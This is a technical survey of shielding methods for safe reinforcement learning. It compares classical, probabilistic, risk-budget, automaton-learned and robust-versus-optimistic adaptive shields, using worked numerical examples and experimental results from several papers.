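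In one example, the agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. After each switch, the valve has to keep its setting for three seconds. If the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, the level can reach at most 93 + 3 · 2 = 99 before the agent may close the valve again. At 94 litres it could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. By the same reasoning, it forbids closing the valve below 4 litres. The shield can apply both limits even if the agent has never been near them.

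Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks only the actions it must. They apply the two-environment argument to each blocked action, constructing an environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which the action creates some chance of a violation whatever the agent does next.

### Limiting choices or overriding them

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a preemptive shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, whereas a post-posed one works with almost any algorithm but can lead the agent to credit a reward to the wrong action.

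When a post-posed shield rejects an action, the designer can penalise the agent for it or assign it the reward earned by the replacement action. Either way, the final policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on after training. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only the version with three ranked choices and no penalty found the best route.

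With both kinds of shield, an action that the model wrongly condemns stays blocked, as in a pessimistic Q-table.

Shielded agents committed no violations in Alshiekh and colleagues' tests on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded agents also learned faster in most tasks. But the grid worlds used exact models, so their results confirm that the calculation works but don't show what happens when the model is wrong.

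### Shields that tolerate some risk

If every action carries some remote possibility of harm, no action passes the classical test. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore use a model with probabilities. For each action, the computer finds the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps, assuming that the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. The shield permits action a if

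δ · risk of a ≤ risk of the safest action in that state

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a risk of 0.02, the shield permits risks of up to 0.04 when δ is 0.5, and permits only the safest action when δ is 1. The limit rises with the risk of the safest action, so if that risk is 0.4, a δ of 0.5 permits risks of up to 0.8. If some action has no risk, any positive δ blocks every action that carries any risk.

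Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man with a look-ahead of ten steps. For one maze, the safety model had about 10¹² states, even though it ignored the dots that Pac-Man collects. An agent could never visit more than a tiny fraction of them, but the shield can assess any of them from the model. The results are averages over 300 training episodes:

| Maze and ghosts | Win rate: no shield / shield | Score: no shield / shield |
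|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 4% / 84% | −360 / 535 |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 4% / 40% | −196 / 254 |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1% / 7% | −221 / −41 |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0% / 0% | −129 / 340 |

An episode ends when Pac-Man wins or a ghost catches him. Even with the shield, he was caught in 16 per cent of episodes in the smallest maze and in practically all of them in the largest. When there were three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep him from being surrounded. In a warehouse with several fork-lift trucks, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16 to 71 per cent.

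Koenighofer and colleagues use a fixed limit instead of a relative one. In their simulation, a drone had to fly past buildings in wind that pushed it off course 5 per cent of the time. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05 over 20 steps, the agent learned faster and collected more reward than with no shield or with a limit of zero.

### Keeping count of risks already taken

Both kinds of probabilistic shield evaluate each action as if the agent will be careful from the next step on, and they repeat this assumption at every step. If the probability of disaster within four steps must not exceed 0.1, the shield always permits an action with a risk of exactly 0.1. An agent that takes this action four times in a row has a 34 per cent chance of disaster. Koenighofer and colleagues accept this weakness, arguing that shields that count earlier risks are harder to compute and block actions because of dangers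 the agent has already survived. A shield strict enough never to permit the risky action could also leave the agent with no permitted action in other states.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do count earlier risks. They add to each state a safety level q, the probability of disaster that the agent may still incur. It starts at the risk threshold. Along with each action, the agent chooses its level q(s′) for every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

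sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q

q(s′) ≥ lowest achievable risk from s′

An unsafe state has a level of 1. The first condition is the Lyapunov condition that Huh and Yang use, except that the agent chooses the values as it goes along.

Suppose q is 0.1 and an action has a 4 per cent chance of disaster. After surviving it once, the agent has a level of at most (0.1 − 0.04) / 0.96 = 0.0625, and after surviving it twice, at most 0.023. It can then no longer take the action with certainty, but if the alternative is harmless it may take it with a probability of 59 per cent, which brings the total risk to exactly 0.1.

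The lowest achievable risks must not be too low, and here the starting value matters again, this time inside the planner. The usual calculation starts every safe state at 0 and works upwards, so stopping it early understates the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also works downwards from high values and stops when the two results nearly agree. (Loops in which the agent could circle forever need separate treatment. Otherwise the high values may never fall, as in the undiscounted table of Castellano and colleagues.)

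An agent behind this shield provably respects the threshold from the first episode, if the shield is given the true safety-relevant transitions. In six simulated tasks, the largest with more than 100,000 states in its safety model, the agent stayed within the threshold and outperformed two standard constrained methods. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent.

Like Huh and Yang's constraint, the guarantee applies to each episode separately, so the total number of falls it allows grows with the number of episodes. In a bridge-crossing task with a threshold of 0.01, it allows an average of three or more falls over the 333 or more training episodes.

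### When the model leaves out a slip

A shield's guarantee holds only in environments that fit its model. Koenighofer and colleagues write that if a model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. In *Fear Field*, Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues say that after a significant change in the environment, a shield cannot guarantee safety until someone updates its model.

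Suppose a robot has to get past a pit, either along a ledge or by a detour. On the ledge it slips into the pit 5 per cent of the time, but the designer's model includes only advancing or staying put. The model correctly gives the detour a 1 per cent chance of a fatal collision. Neither route has any other danger.

| Shield | If the model includes the slip | If the model omits the slip |
|---|---|---|
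| Classical | Permits neither route | Permits only the ledge |
| Relative, δ = 0.5 | Permits only the detour | Permits only the ledge |
| Fixed limit of 0.02 | Permits only the detour | Permits both |
| Risk budget of 0.02 | Permits the detour, or a mixture with the ledge up to one time in four | Permits both |

With the classical and relative shields, the omission makes the ledge look perfectly safe. The detour then looks unacceptable by comparison, so the shield forces the robot onto the ledge, which is the more dangerous route. A robot that uses the ledge 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of falling.

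A Q-table that starts at 0 has a similar error, but its estimate of the risk rises after each fall. A shield computed in advance does not change, so it allows the same move again if someone puts the robot back on the ledge.

In the classical construction, the shield can even switch off when the agent observes something the abstraction excludes. The game then moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, which counts as won whatever happens next. They justify this by requiring the agent to be safe only in environments that fit the abstraction. Suppose the robot's first slip is towards the wall and does no harm. The abstraction excluded that slip too, so the construction, taken literally, permits every action for the rest of the run, including a step into the pit.

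A model built from data can easily omit possible transitions. Jansen and colleagues estimate how ghosts move by counting their moves in small mazes, so a move that never occurred gets a probability of zero. If a ghost makes a certain turn one time in a hundred, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 observations will not include it. They pool observations in which Pac-Man is in roughly the same direction and at a similar distance, which gives them more data for each case but assumes that finer differences do not affect the ghosts. They also mention softmax weighting, which would give every move some probability, as an alternative to plain frequencies.

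Including impossible outcomes in a model is much less harmful than leaving out possible ones. If the water tank's designer allows for an inflow of 3 litres a second when the true maximum is 2, the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 90 litres, instead of 93. But if the true maximum is 3 and the designer allows for only 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could take the level to 102. A designer who is unsure whether an outcome is possible should therefore include it, or use an interval model if the doubt is about probabilities, although adding too many outcomes can leave the agent with no permitted actions.

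### An automaton learned during training

Waga and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start without a model. While the agent trains, a program arranges the agent's recorded runs in a tree, where each node is one history of actions and responses. The RPNI algorithm then merges nodes that appear equivalent. This produces a deterministic automaton, a model in which each action and response leads to exactly one next state. The program solves the classical game on this automaton and repeats the process as new runs come in.

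Such an automaton contains many actions with no recorded outcome. The classical construction would block them, because no known transition keeps the agent in the winning region. Waga and colleagues reject this pessimistic default because it blocks actions without evidence of harm and prevents the exploration that learning requires. They instead send every missing transition to an extra state that counts as safe forever. The shield still blocks an action in a state if any recorded response from the environment led to a violation, even if other responses were harmless or remain unknown.

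A single untried action is also enough to keep a state in the winning region. The shield removes a state only after the records show that every action in it is unsafe, just as the barrier learner has to flag every action before it rules a state out.

Merging histories extends verdicts to situations the agent has not experienced. Suppose a robot goes right and then up, tries to go right again and hits a wall. In another run it goes up and then right, which brings it to the same square, but it does not try to go right again. The tree treats the two paths as separate histories. If the program merges them, the shield also stops the robot from going right at the end of the second path, even though it never hit the wall in that run.

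Standard RPNI merges nodes unless the records contradict each other, and early in training there are few records to do so. Waga and colleagues require positive evidence as well: both nodes must share a sequence of actions and responses longer than a setting called MinDepth. Apart from rounding, they calculate it as

MinDepth = smaller of 5 and (maximum episode length − average length) / average length

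With a maximum of 100 steps, MinDepth is 5 when episodes average 10 steps, 3 when they average 25 and 1 when they average 50. Episodes tend to get longer as the agent learns to avoid failure, so merging usually becomes easier during training.

Merging fills a gap in one history with a result from another. Because missing transitions already count as safe, this can cause the shield to block more actions, never fewer. A low MinDepth therefore makes the shield more cautious, but also more likely to block a harmless action because two different places looked alike for a few steps.

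Waga and colleagues compared dynamic shielding with unshielded learning and with the safe padding of Cautious RL on seven tasks, training 30 agents per method on each. Dynamic shielding had the fewest training episodes with violations in all seven. Compared with unshielded learning, it reduced these episodes by about 77 per cent in car racing, but by only 20 per cent, from 6,996 to 5,623, in a grid with a second robot that moved randomly. They explain that safe padding often found no permitted action, and the agent then explored as if it had no shield.

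The final policies differed most in four tasks:

| Task | Reward: unshielded / safe padding / dynamic | Safe test episodes: unshielded / safe padding / dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | −147.6 / −139.6 / −92.9 | 57% / 67% / 100% |
| Car racing | 375.5 / 509.3 / 622.1 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Grid with second robot | 0.37 / 0.46 / 0.07 | 80% / 85% / 73% |
| Robot on a pavement | 0.93 / 0.90 / 0.67 | 93% / 89% / 89% |

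Waga and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last two tasks to merging that blocked useful exploration. In the other three tasks, dynamic shielding earned slightly more reward than the alternatives, and every method's final policies were completely safe.

Their safety theorem applies once the automaton reproduces the real system's behaviour. They expect this only in the limit, if the agent eventually tries every permitted action and episodes are long enough to reach every state. The theorem also requires the agent's action and the environment's observed response to determine the system's next state, so they removed other randomness from the tasks. If the robot sometimes slipped on the floor without any observable cause, the same history could lead to different results, and no deterministic automaton would fit the records.

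### One assumption for training and another for use

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler and colleagues (2022) handle slips by learning a Markov decision process in rounds. In each round, the agent explores and records its runs. A program then learns the model from all the runs recorded so far and uses it to compute a probabilistic shield, and the agent explores behind that shield in the next round.

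The learning algorithm, IOALERGIA, also starts from a tree of histories and merges those that look alike. For each action and observation, it compares how often the observation followed the action in the two histories. It treats the histories as different if these frequencies differ by at least

( √(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂) ) · √( ½ · ln(2/ε) )

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of trials and ε is the significance setting. It applies the same test to the states that follow. A smaller ε raises the tolerance and leads to more merging. If one of the histories has no trials of an action, the test finds no difference, and after merging that history takes over the other's results.

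This kind of merging, unlike that in Waga and colleagues' automaton, can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose an action led to an accident in 8 of 100 trials after one history and in none of 300 after another. With ε at 0.05, the tolerance is 0.21, which exceeds the 0.08 difference between the accident rates, so the algorithm may merge the histories. The estimated risk after the first history then falls from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. If a completely safe action is also available, a shield with Tappler and colleagues' safety threshold of 0.95 blocks the risky action at 8 per cent but permits it at 2 per cent. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the tolerance is 0.07 and the histories stay separate.

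A Q-learning agent explored 24 slippery grid worlds with a look-ahead of two steps. As it explored more, the learned models improved and the resulting shields prevented many violations. A two-step look-ahead cannot detect a slide that ends in a crash three steps later, however accurate the model.

During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that an untried action leaves the agent in the same state. If the risk estimate is based on the safest later choices, those choices can include repeating the untried action until the look-ahead ends. The untried action then has an estimated risk of 0 in any state that is not itself a violation, even if every action the agent has tried there is dangerous.

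For the final shield, they reverse the assumption and treat every untried action as leading to a state that counts as a violation. They don't do this during training because blocking insufficiently explored behaviour would prohibit exploration, and the model could never improve. After training, the agent no longer needs to gather data, so the same block may be desirable. The agent loses only the reward it could have reached through the untried actions.

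The reversal protects the agent in use, but the agent still faces the dangers of first attempts during training. The protection also depends on how much exploration counts as sufficient. If a single trial were enough, an agent trying an action with a 20 per cent chance of a fatal slip would survive that trial four times out of five. Without data from merged histories, the final shield would then estimate the action's risk as 0.

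## Shields that update as data arrive: robust and optimistic versions compared

Tappler and colleagues treat untried actions as harmless during training and as fatal afterwards. An interval model allows a direct comparison of the two assumptions because it gives both a best and a worst case from the same data. The August 2026 paper that introduced adaptive probabilistic shielding makes this comparison. Its agent knows the transition graph but none of the probabilities. The agent starts without data, records the outcome of every action, and recomputes its shield every 1,000 episodes from all recorded outcomes.

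The known graph is substantial prior knowledge. As *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, no number of samples alone can prove that a transition is absent.

### Intervals in place of probabilities

An interval model gives every possible transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability. A transition that the graph rules out has probability 0, and if an action has only one possible outcome, that outcome has probability 1. Every other transition starts with an interval that covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses 0.0001 to 0.9999. An unvisited state-action pair therefore starts with a range of values instead of a single one. If a fall is one of several possible outcomes of an action, for example, its initial probability is anywhere between 0.01 and 99.99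 per cent.

The developers compared three ways of updating the model, which they took from Suilen and colleagues. The first, called PAC (for "probably approximately correct"), puts a margin of η on either side of the estimated probability:

η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

N is the number of times the agent has tried the state-action pair, and δ_T is the accepted chance of error for one transition. To get a guarantee for the whole model, the designer divides a total accepted chance of error, δ, among all the uncertain transitions. For example, a grid of 400 states with four actions per state and two possible outcomes per action has 3,200 transitions. With δ at 0.1, the margin is 0.24 after 100 trials, 0.07 after 1,000 and 0.02 after 10,000. Before the first trial the margin is infinite, so the interval runs from a tiny positive minimum to 1.

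The conference version of the paper by Suilen and colleagues misstates this formula. It divides the margin by the number of transitions, instead of dividing the chance of error by that number. In the grid above, that would shrink the margin after 1,000 trials from 0.07 to about 0.00001, and the shield would treat the observed frequencies as almost exact. A later version corrects the mistake.

The second estimator, linearly updating intervals or LUI, moves both ends of the interval towards the observed frequency:

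new bound = (n · old bound + k) / (n + N)

Here k is the number of the N trials that had the given outcome, and n is the weight of the starting interval, in trials. The weight is 10 if the data agree with the current intervals and 5 if they lie outside them, so the estimate moves away from a contradicted assumption faster. After 100 trials with five falls, the interval for the probability of a fall is 4.5 to 13.6 per cent. After 1,000 trials with 50 falls, it is 5.0 to 5.9 per cent, whereas the PAC interval would still include 12 per cent.

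LUI needs less data because it gives no statistical guarantee. Its intervals shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of trials, but the random error in the observed frequency shrinks only as 1/√N. If the true chance of a fall is 5 per cent, the chance that the upper bound is below it is 0.6 per cent after 100 trials, 8 per cent after 1,000 and 33 per cent after 10,000. After 10,000 trials the error is usually a small fraction of a percentage point, so it matters only for actions whose risk is very close to the threshold.

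LUI can also adapt to a changing environment. Suilen and colleagues cap the weight of past data, for instance at 30 trials, so that new data always affect the estimates. They tested this on a chain of 30 states, swapping the transition probabilities partway through, and only LUI found the best policy both before and after the swap. PAC's guarantee assumes the probabilities stay fixed.

The third estimator, maximum a posteriori (MAP), produces a single number instead of an interval. It starts with equal pseudo-counts for all possible outcomes. With the prior Suilen and colleagues use, an untried action with two outcomes has an estimated 50 per cent chance of each, and the prior carries the weight of 18 trials. They found that policies computed with this estimator often performed worse than it predicted.

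### One interval, two verdicts

To compute the risk of an action, a robust shield assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow:

robust risk(s, a) = largest value, over the allowed probabilities p, of [ sum over s′ of p(s′) · (smallest robust risk(s′, a′)) ]

An optimistic shield uses the smallest value instead of the largest. In both versions the probabilities must add up to 1, so the robust calculation assigns as much probability as it can to the most dangerous next state, then to the second most dangerous, and so on. Both versions look a fixed number of steps ahead, as Jansen and colleagues' shield does.

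The shield then applies a rule that Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed for learning from a fixed set of recorded data:

1. Permit every action whose risk is below the threshold.
2. If there is none, permit the action with the lowest risk and any others within a small distance κ of it.

If the data put the risk of an action between 10 and 30 per cent and the threshold is 20 per cent, the robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while the optimistic shield uses the lower bound and permits it. With enough data the two would agree, because the interval would shrink until it lay entirely on one side of the threshold. But a blocked action yields no data, so if the true risk is 15 per cent, the robust shield can go on blocking an acceptable action indefinitely. If the true risk is 25 per cent,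 the optimistic shield lets the agent keep taking an unacceptable action until the lower bound rises above 20 per cent.

The estimator determines how long these errors last. The following figures are for the 3,200-transition grid, with a 5 per cent threshold and an action that either causes a crash or ends the episode safely. They assume that the shield updates after every trial and that the PAC interval is centred on the observed frequency.

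| Shield | Permits a harmless action | Blocks an action that crashes 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, PAC | After about 2,200 trials | From the start |
| MAP | After 163 trials | From the start |
| Robust, LUI | After 95 trials | From the start |
| Optimistic, LUI | From the start | Usually after the first crash |
| Optimistic, PAC | From the start | After about 250 trials, with 50 crashes |

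PAC's wide intervals protect the agent behind a robust shield, but they also make that shield very slow to permit anything. With an optimistic shield, the same intervals work against the agent, which crashes dozens of times before the shield classifies an action as dangerous.

Only the robust shield with PAC intervals has a finite-data guarantee. Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action it permits has a true risk no higher than the threshold. Their theorem assumes that every state has at least one action that passes the first test. In a state with no such action, the second test applies and may permit an action of any risk, provided no other action looks safer. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the parts of the table with the fewest data.

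In their own setting, the agent improves an existing policy using recorded data, without exploring. Where data are scarce, it follows the existing policy with the blocked actions removed. They ran each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks. In the largest, a version of Pac-Man with 118,000 states, the average score of the worst 1 per cent of runs with the shield was higher than the average of all runs without it, for every size of data set. On a slippery grid with holes, small data sets produced policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

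### Before the first data

Before any data arrive, a robust shield classifies almost every action as unsafe, except those whose outcomes are certain from the graph. If the agent can slip straight into a pit when it makes a move, the worst case allowed by the starting interval is that it does so with a probability of 99.99 per cent. If it can slip only to the edge of the pit, but can then slip in on any further move, the worst-case probability of falling in is 0.9999 × 0.9999, or 99.98 per cent. Even ten squares from the pit, the worst case is 99.9 per cent if the agent can slip towards the pit on every move.

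No move here meets a 5 per cent risk threshold, so the shield applies its second rule. The developers set κ at 1 percentage point. The estimated risks of the two moves beside the pit differ by only 0.01 points, so the shield permits both, although the true risks may be 50 per cent and 1 per cent. The optimistic shield also permits both, because each has a best-case risk of at most about 0.01 per cent. An extremely pessimistic assumption can therefore restrict the agent little more than an extremely optimistic one. Mitta and colleagues' agent had the same problem when its prior made every action near an unsafe square look equally bad.

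In the experiments, both kinds of shield started out permissive, but under different rules. Until the first update, after 1,000 episodes, the robust and MAP versions mostly used the fallback, while the optimistic versions mostly found actions that met the threshold. The first update then changed the set of permitted actions so much that the agent in effect faced a new task. Its reward fell temporarily in three of the five environments and recovered as the policy adapted.

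### Five environments

The developers tested 21 configurations and ran each 100 times. Their agent used ordinary Q-learning with a penalty for violations. The default shield was robust, used LUI, and looked 100 steps ahead with a threshold of 5 per cent. The five tasks were:

- Aircraft: keep a vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
- Antlion: walk around a predator, with slips towards it becoming more likely nearby.
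- Sinkholes: reach one of several goals on slippery ground with holes.
- Crossroads: choose between a safe road and a better-paid one with a risk at every step, then follow it for 100 steps.
- Gravity: visit checkpoints near a gravity well without being dragged into it.

One baseline agent had no shield and relied on the penalty alone. The other had a shield computed from the true probabilities, so its results show how well the method could do with perfect information.

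In most tasks, the default shield allowed about as many violations during training as the fully informed one. The unshielded agent did worst in the last two tasks, where the reward for risky behaviour outweighed the penalty. Its final policy was unsafe in 40.1 per cent of episodes at the crossroads and in 99.2 per cent near the gravity well. With the default shield, these figures fell to 0 and 3.9 per cent.

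This reduced the agent's reward, and the reduction was large near the gravity well. There the agent earned 30.35 without a shield, 19.86 with the fully informed shield and 8.27 with the default one. With robust PAC intervals it earned −2.56, though its final policy was never unsafe. The developers note that PAC sometimes failed to produce precise enough estimates, which is expected because the method needs thousands of trials before it permits a harmless action.

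In the antlion task, the two robust shields were safer than an optimistic one but earned less reward. The final policy was unsafe in 2.8 per cent of episodes with robust PAC, 4.5 per cent with robust LUI and 6.0 per cent with the optimistic shield. MAP did badly, and in the run for which the developers mapped the agent's movements, the agent hardly left the area around its starting point. MAP's prior is a plausible cause, because it makes every untried slip as likely as the intended move.

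### How caution held the aircraft to a worse route

In the aircraft task the order was reversed. The two robust shields ended with 8.2 and 8.3 per cent of episodes unsafe, while a less cautious version ended with 5.2 per cent. According to the developers, the agent finds an imperfect route early and uses it often. Its intervals narrow along that route and stay wide elsewhere, so the route looks safest, and the robust shield later forces the agent to stay on it.

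The effect is easy to reproduce with numbers. Suppose the agent has taken a familiar route 1,000 times and had 80 accidents, and a second route is harmless but untried. With LUI, the intervals are

familiar route: 7.9 to 8.9 per cent

untried route: 0.01 to 99.99 per cent

The robust shield estimates the risk of an accident at 8.9 per cent on the familiar route and 99.99 per cent on the untried one. Neither is below 5 per cent, so it falls back on the safest action and permits only the familiar route. The optimistic shield's estimates are 7.9 and 0.01 per cent, so it blocks the familiar route and sends the agent down the untried one, which happens to be harmless. If the untried route instead caused an accident one time in five, the optimistic shield would still have sent the agent there at first. Once accidents had raised its estimate for that route above the threshold, it would fall back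 on the familiar one. The final policy would then be the same under both shields, but the agent would have had more accidents under the optimistic one.

In the aircraft task, the other plane's random movements made the estimates slow to improve, so few actions met the 5 per cent threshold and the shield used its fallback most of the time. This explains how the shielded policy could be unsafe in more than 8 per cent of episodes.

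If early data can hold an agent to a poor route, updating the shield sooner may make matters worse. The developers varied the interval between updates for the default shield:

| Task | Every 250 episodes: reward / unsafe | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 / 12.9% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74 / 9.7% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71 / 5.4% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
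| Crossroads | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% |
| Gravity | −2.32 / 0.0% | 8.27 / 3.9% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

With updates every 250 episodes, the final policy was less safe in three tasks. This fits the explanation, since 250 episodes provide data on fewer alternatives. In the gravity task, frequent updates made the agent safer but much less successful. The developers conclude only that no one interval suits every task. These figures cover only the final policies. During training, a longer wait for the first update also leaves the agent with the nearly empty shield for more episodes.

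### A road longer than the look-ahead

At the crossroads, the length of the look-ahead made more difference than anything the agent learned. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent chose the road with the higher reward, and 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With 100 steps or more, it chose the safe road and no episodes were unsafe, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

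The risk is present at every step, so the shorter look-ahead still covers some of it. If the risk is the same at each step, a total of 40.1 per cent over 100 steps means about 0.5 per cent per step. The risk would then be 32 per cent over 75 steps, and even over 12 steps it would be 6 per cent, which is above the threshold. A shield that only checked whether the agent would meet an unsafe state should therefore have blocked the risky road.

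The result makes sense if the shield also required the agent to reach a target. Galesloot and colleagues' rule uses the probability of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state. If the crossroads task used a similar requirement, a look-ahead of 75 steps would be too short to reach the end of either road. Both roads would have a success probability of 0, so the fallback would treat them as equally bad and permit both, and the agent would take the one with the higher reward. At 100 steps, the agent is certain to reach the end of the safe road, so the shield can distinguish the two roads.

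Near the gravity well, the change was gradual:

| Look-ahead (steps) | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In the other three tasks the look-ahead hardly affected safety. Aircraft episodes last only 20 steps, so a longer look-ahead reveals nothing more. A designer can't learn the right length from the agent's early data, because those data don't show whether the shield is looking far enough ahead. The designer has to know how long the agent may be committed to a choice before the consequences appear.

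### Random actions that bypass the shield

In these experiments, the agent took a random action on 5 per cent of steps. The shield did not restrict these actions, so the agent picked from all its actions, including the blocked ones.

A robust shield blocks actions it has no data on as well as those known to be dangerous, because both have a high upper bound on risk. In another version that was tested, the agent's random actions also had to satisfy the shield. Once the agent had found one acceptable route, it eventually stopped trying anything new. This did no harm in some tasks, where the first route was good enough, but in the antlion and gravity tasks it kept the agent from finding more rewarding routes.

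The exemption yields data slowly. In the example of the two routes, the untried action would need 46 harmless trials to come within 1 percentage point of the familiar route, at which point the robust shield would permit it. An agent with four actions picks a particular one at random on 1.25 per cent of its visits to the state, so 46 trials take about 3,700 visits. A new route with several uncertain steps takes even longer, because each step needs its own trials and the agent seldom makes two random moves in a row.

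The exemption also means that no guarantee about the shield applies to training as a whole. Suppose one of the four actions in a state is fatal and the data have made this certain. Even with a perfect shield, the agent still takes that action on 1.25 per cent of its visits, which gives a 22 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 20 visits. The random choice could exclude actions whose lower bound is already above the threshold, since the agent has nothing useful to learn from them. This would mean using the optimistic shield for exploration and the robust one for everything else. During exploration, it would protect the agent only from dangers it already knows about.

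Suilen and colleagues similarly have their agent explore with the policy that is best under the most favourable probabilities, then deliver the policy that is best under the least favourable ones. They assume free access to samples, so an accident during exploration has no consequences. For agents without such access, the developers of adaptive shielding suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening the threshold over time, but they have not yet tested this. The agent would then have the least protection in its first episodes, when it has the most untried actions.

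## Shields that need samples of every state and action

The robust shield with PAC intervals has a finite-data guarantee but needs thousands of trials before it permits a harmless action. Two other methods from 2026 also guarantee safety after a finite number of samples. One takes all its samples from a simulator before the agent starts, and the other collects them while the agent learns.

### A risk budget for the worst case

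*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, adapts the risk-budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues to a designer who knows the transition probabilities only as intervals. The agent still carries a safety level q, the probability of disaster that it may yet incur, and it still chooses a level q(s′) for each possible next state. The levels now have to satisfy the condition for the worst probabilities within the intervals:

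largest value, over the allowed probabilities p, of [ sum over s′ of p(s′) · q(s′) ] ≤ q

If the agent picks between actions at random, the average of these values must be at most q. Each q(s′) must also be at least the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee from s′ in the worst case.

In the earlier example, q was 0.1 and an action had a 4 per cent chance of disaster. Suppose the data show only that the chance is at most 8 per cent. After surviving the action once, the agent has a level of at most (0.1 − 0.08) / 0.92 = 0.022, so it may repeat the action with a probability of at most 27 per cent. If the true chance is 4 per cent, its total risk is about 5 per cent, so the agent uses only about half its budget.

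The soundness theorem states that if every true probability lies within its interval, every policy that obeys the shield stays within the risk threshold. The agent also always has a permitted choice. Apart from a small computational error, the shield permits every policy that meets the threshold in the worst case, so any excess caution comes from the width of the intervals.

The method produces a shield only if some policy meets the threshold from the starting state in the worst case, whereas the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) falls back on the least risky action if no policy does.

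### What a hundred harmless trials rule out

The intervals come from a formula that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For an outcome that has not occurred in n trials, the lower bound is 0 and

upper bound = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n)

where τ is the accepted chance that this interval is wrong. If the outcome had exactly this probability, n trials would all miss it with a probability of only τ/2. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound is 0.31 after 10 trials and 0.036 after 100. Before the first trial it is 1, so an untried pair counts as certain to lead to the most dangerous next state it could have.

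As with the PAC intervals, a guarantee for the whole model requires wider intervals. The earlier grid of 400 states has 3,200 transitions, but if the graph is unknown, any state might follow any pair, which makes 640,000 possible transitions. With 95 per cent confidence, the upper bounds for an unseen outcome are:

| Trials | One interval alone | Whole grid, known graph | Whole grid, unknown graph |
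|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.0037 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

These bounds are much tighter than the PAC margin used for adaptive shields, which would still be 0.077 after 1,000 trials with the known graph. They can still be too wide for a shield to exist. Suppose the safest route takes 20 steps, and at each step the graph allows a fatal outcome that never happens. To keep the worst-case risk over the whole route within 5 per cent, the upper bound at each step has to fall to 0.26 per cent. That takes about 4,600 samples of each of the 20 state-action pairs.

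### A fatal transition rarer than the assumed minimum

The upper bound never reaches zero, however large n becomes, because any number of harmless trials is consistent with an outcome that is sufficiently rare as well as one that is impossible. If the graph is unknown, every action might therefore still lead directly to an unsafe state, and every step uses part of the budget.

Designers usually address this by specifying a minimum probability, p_min, for every transition that exists. Roderick and colleagues' method also needs p_min. Once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 − p_min, any other outcome would have a probability below p_min, so the shield treats all unseen outcomes as impossible.

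Suppose an action has led to the same harmless state every time, and the designer sets p_min at 0.01. With a single interval at 95 per cent confidence, the lower bound for that state passes 0.99 after 368 samples. In reality, the action is fatal with probability 0.001. The chance that 368 samples contain no fatal outcome is 69 per cent, and the shield then classes the action as free of risk. (If the probability had really been 0.01, the chance of missing it would have been 2.5 per cent.)

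An agent that takes this action 100 times in an episode has a 9.5 per cent chance of being destroyed, even if the designer set a threshold of 5 per cent. Without the assumed minimum, the upper bound on the fatal probability from the same samples would have been 1 per cent, and the agent would have been guaranteed permission for only five uses per episode. The stated confidence holds only if p_min is correct, so it does not account for this error.

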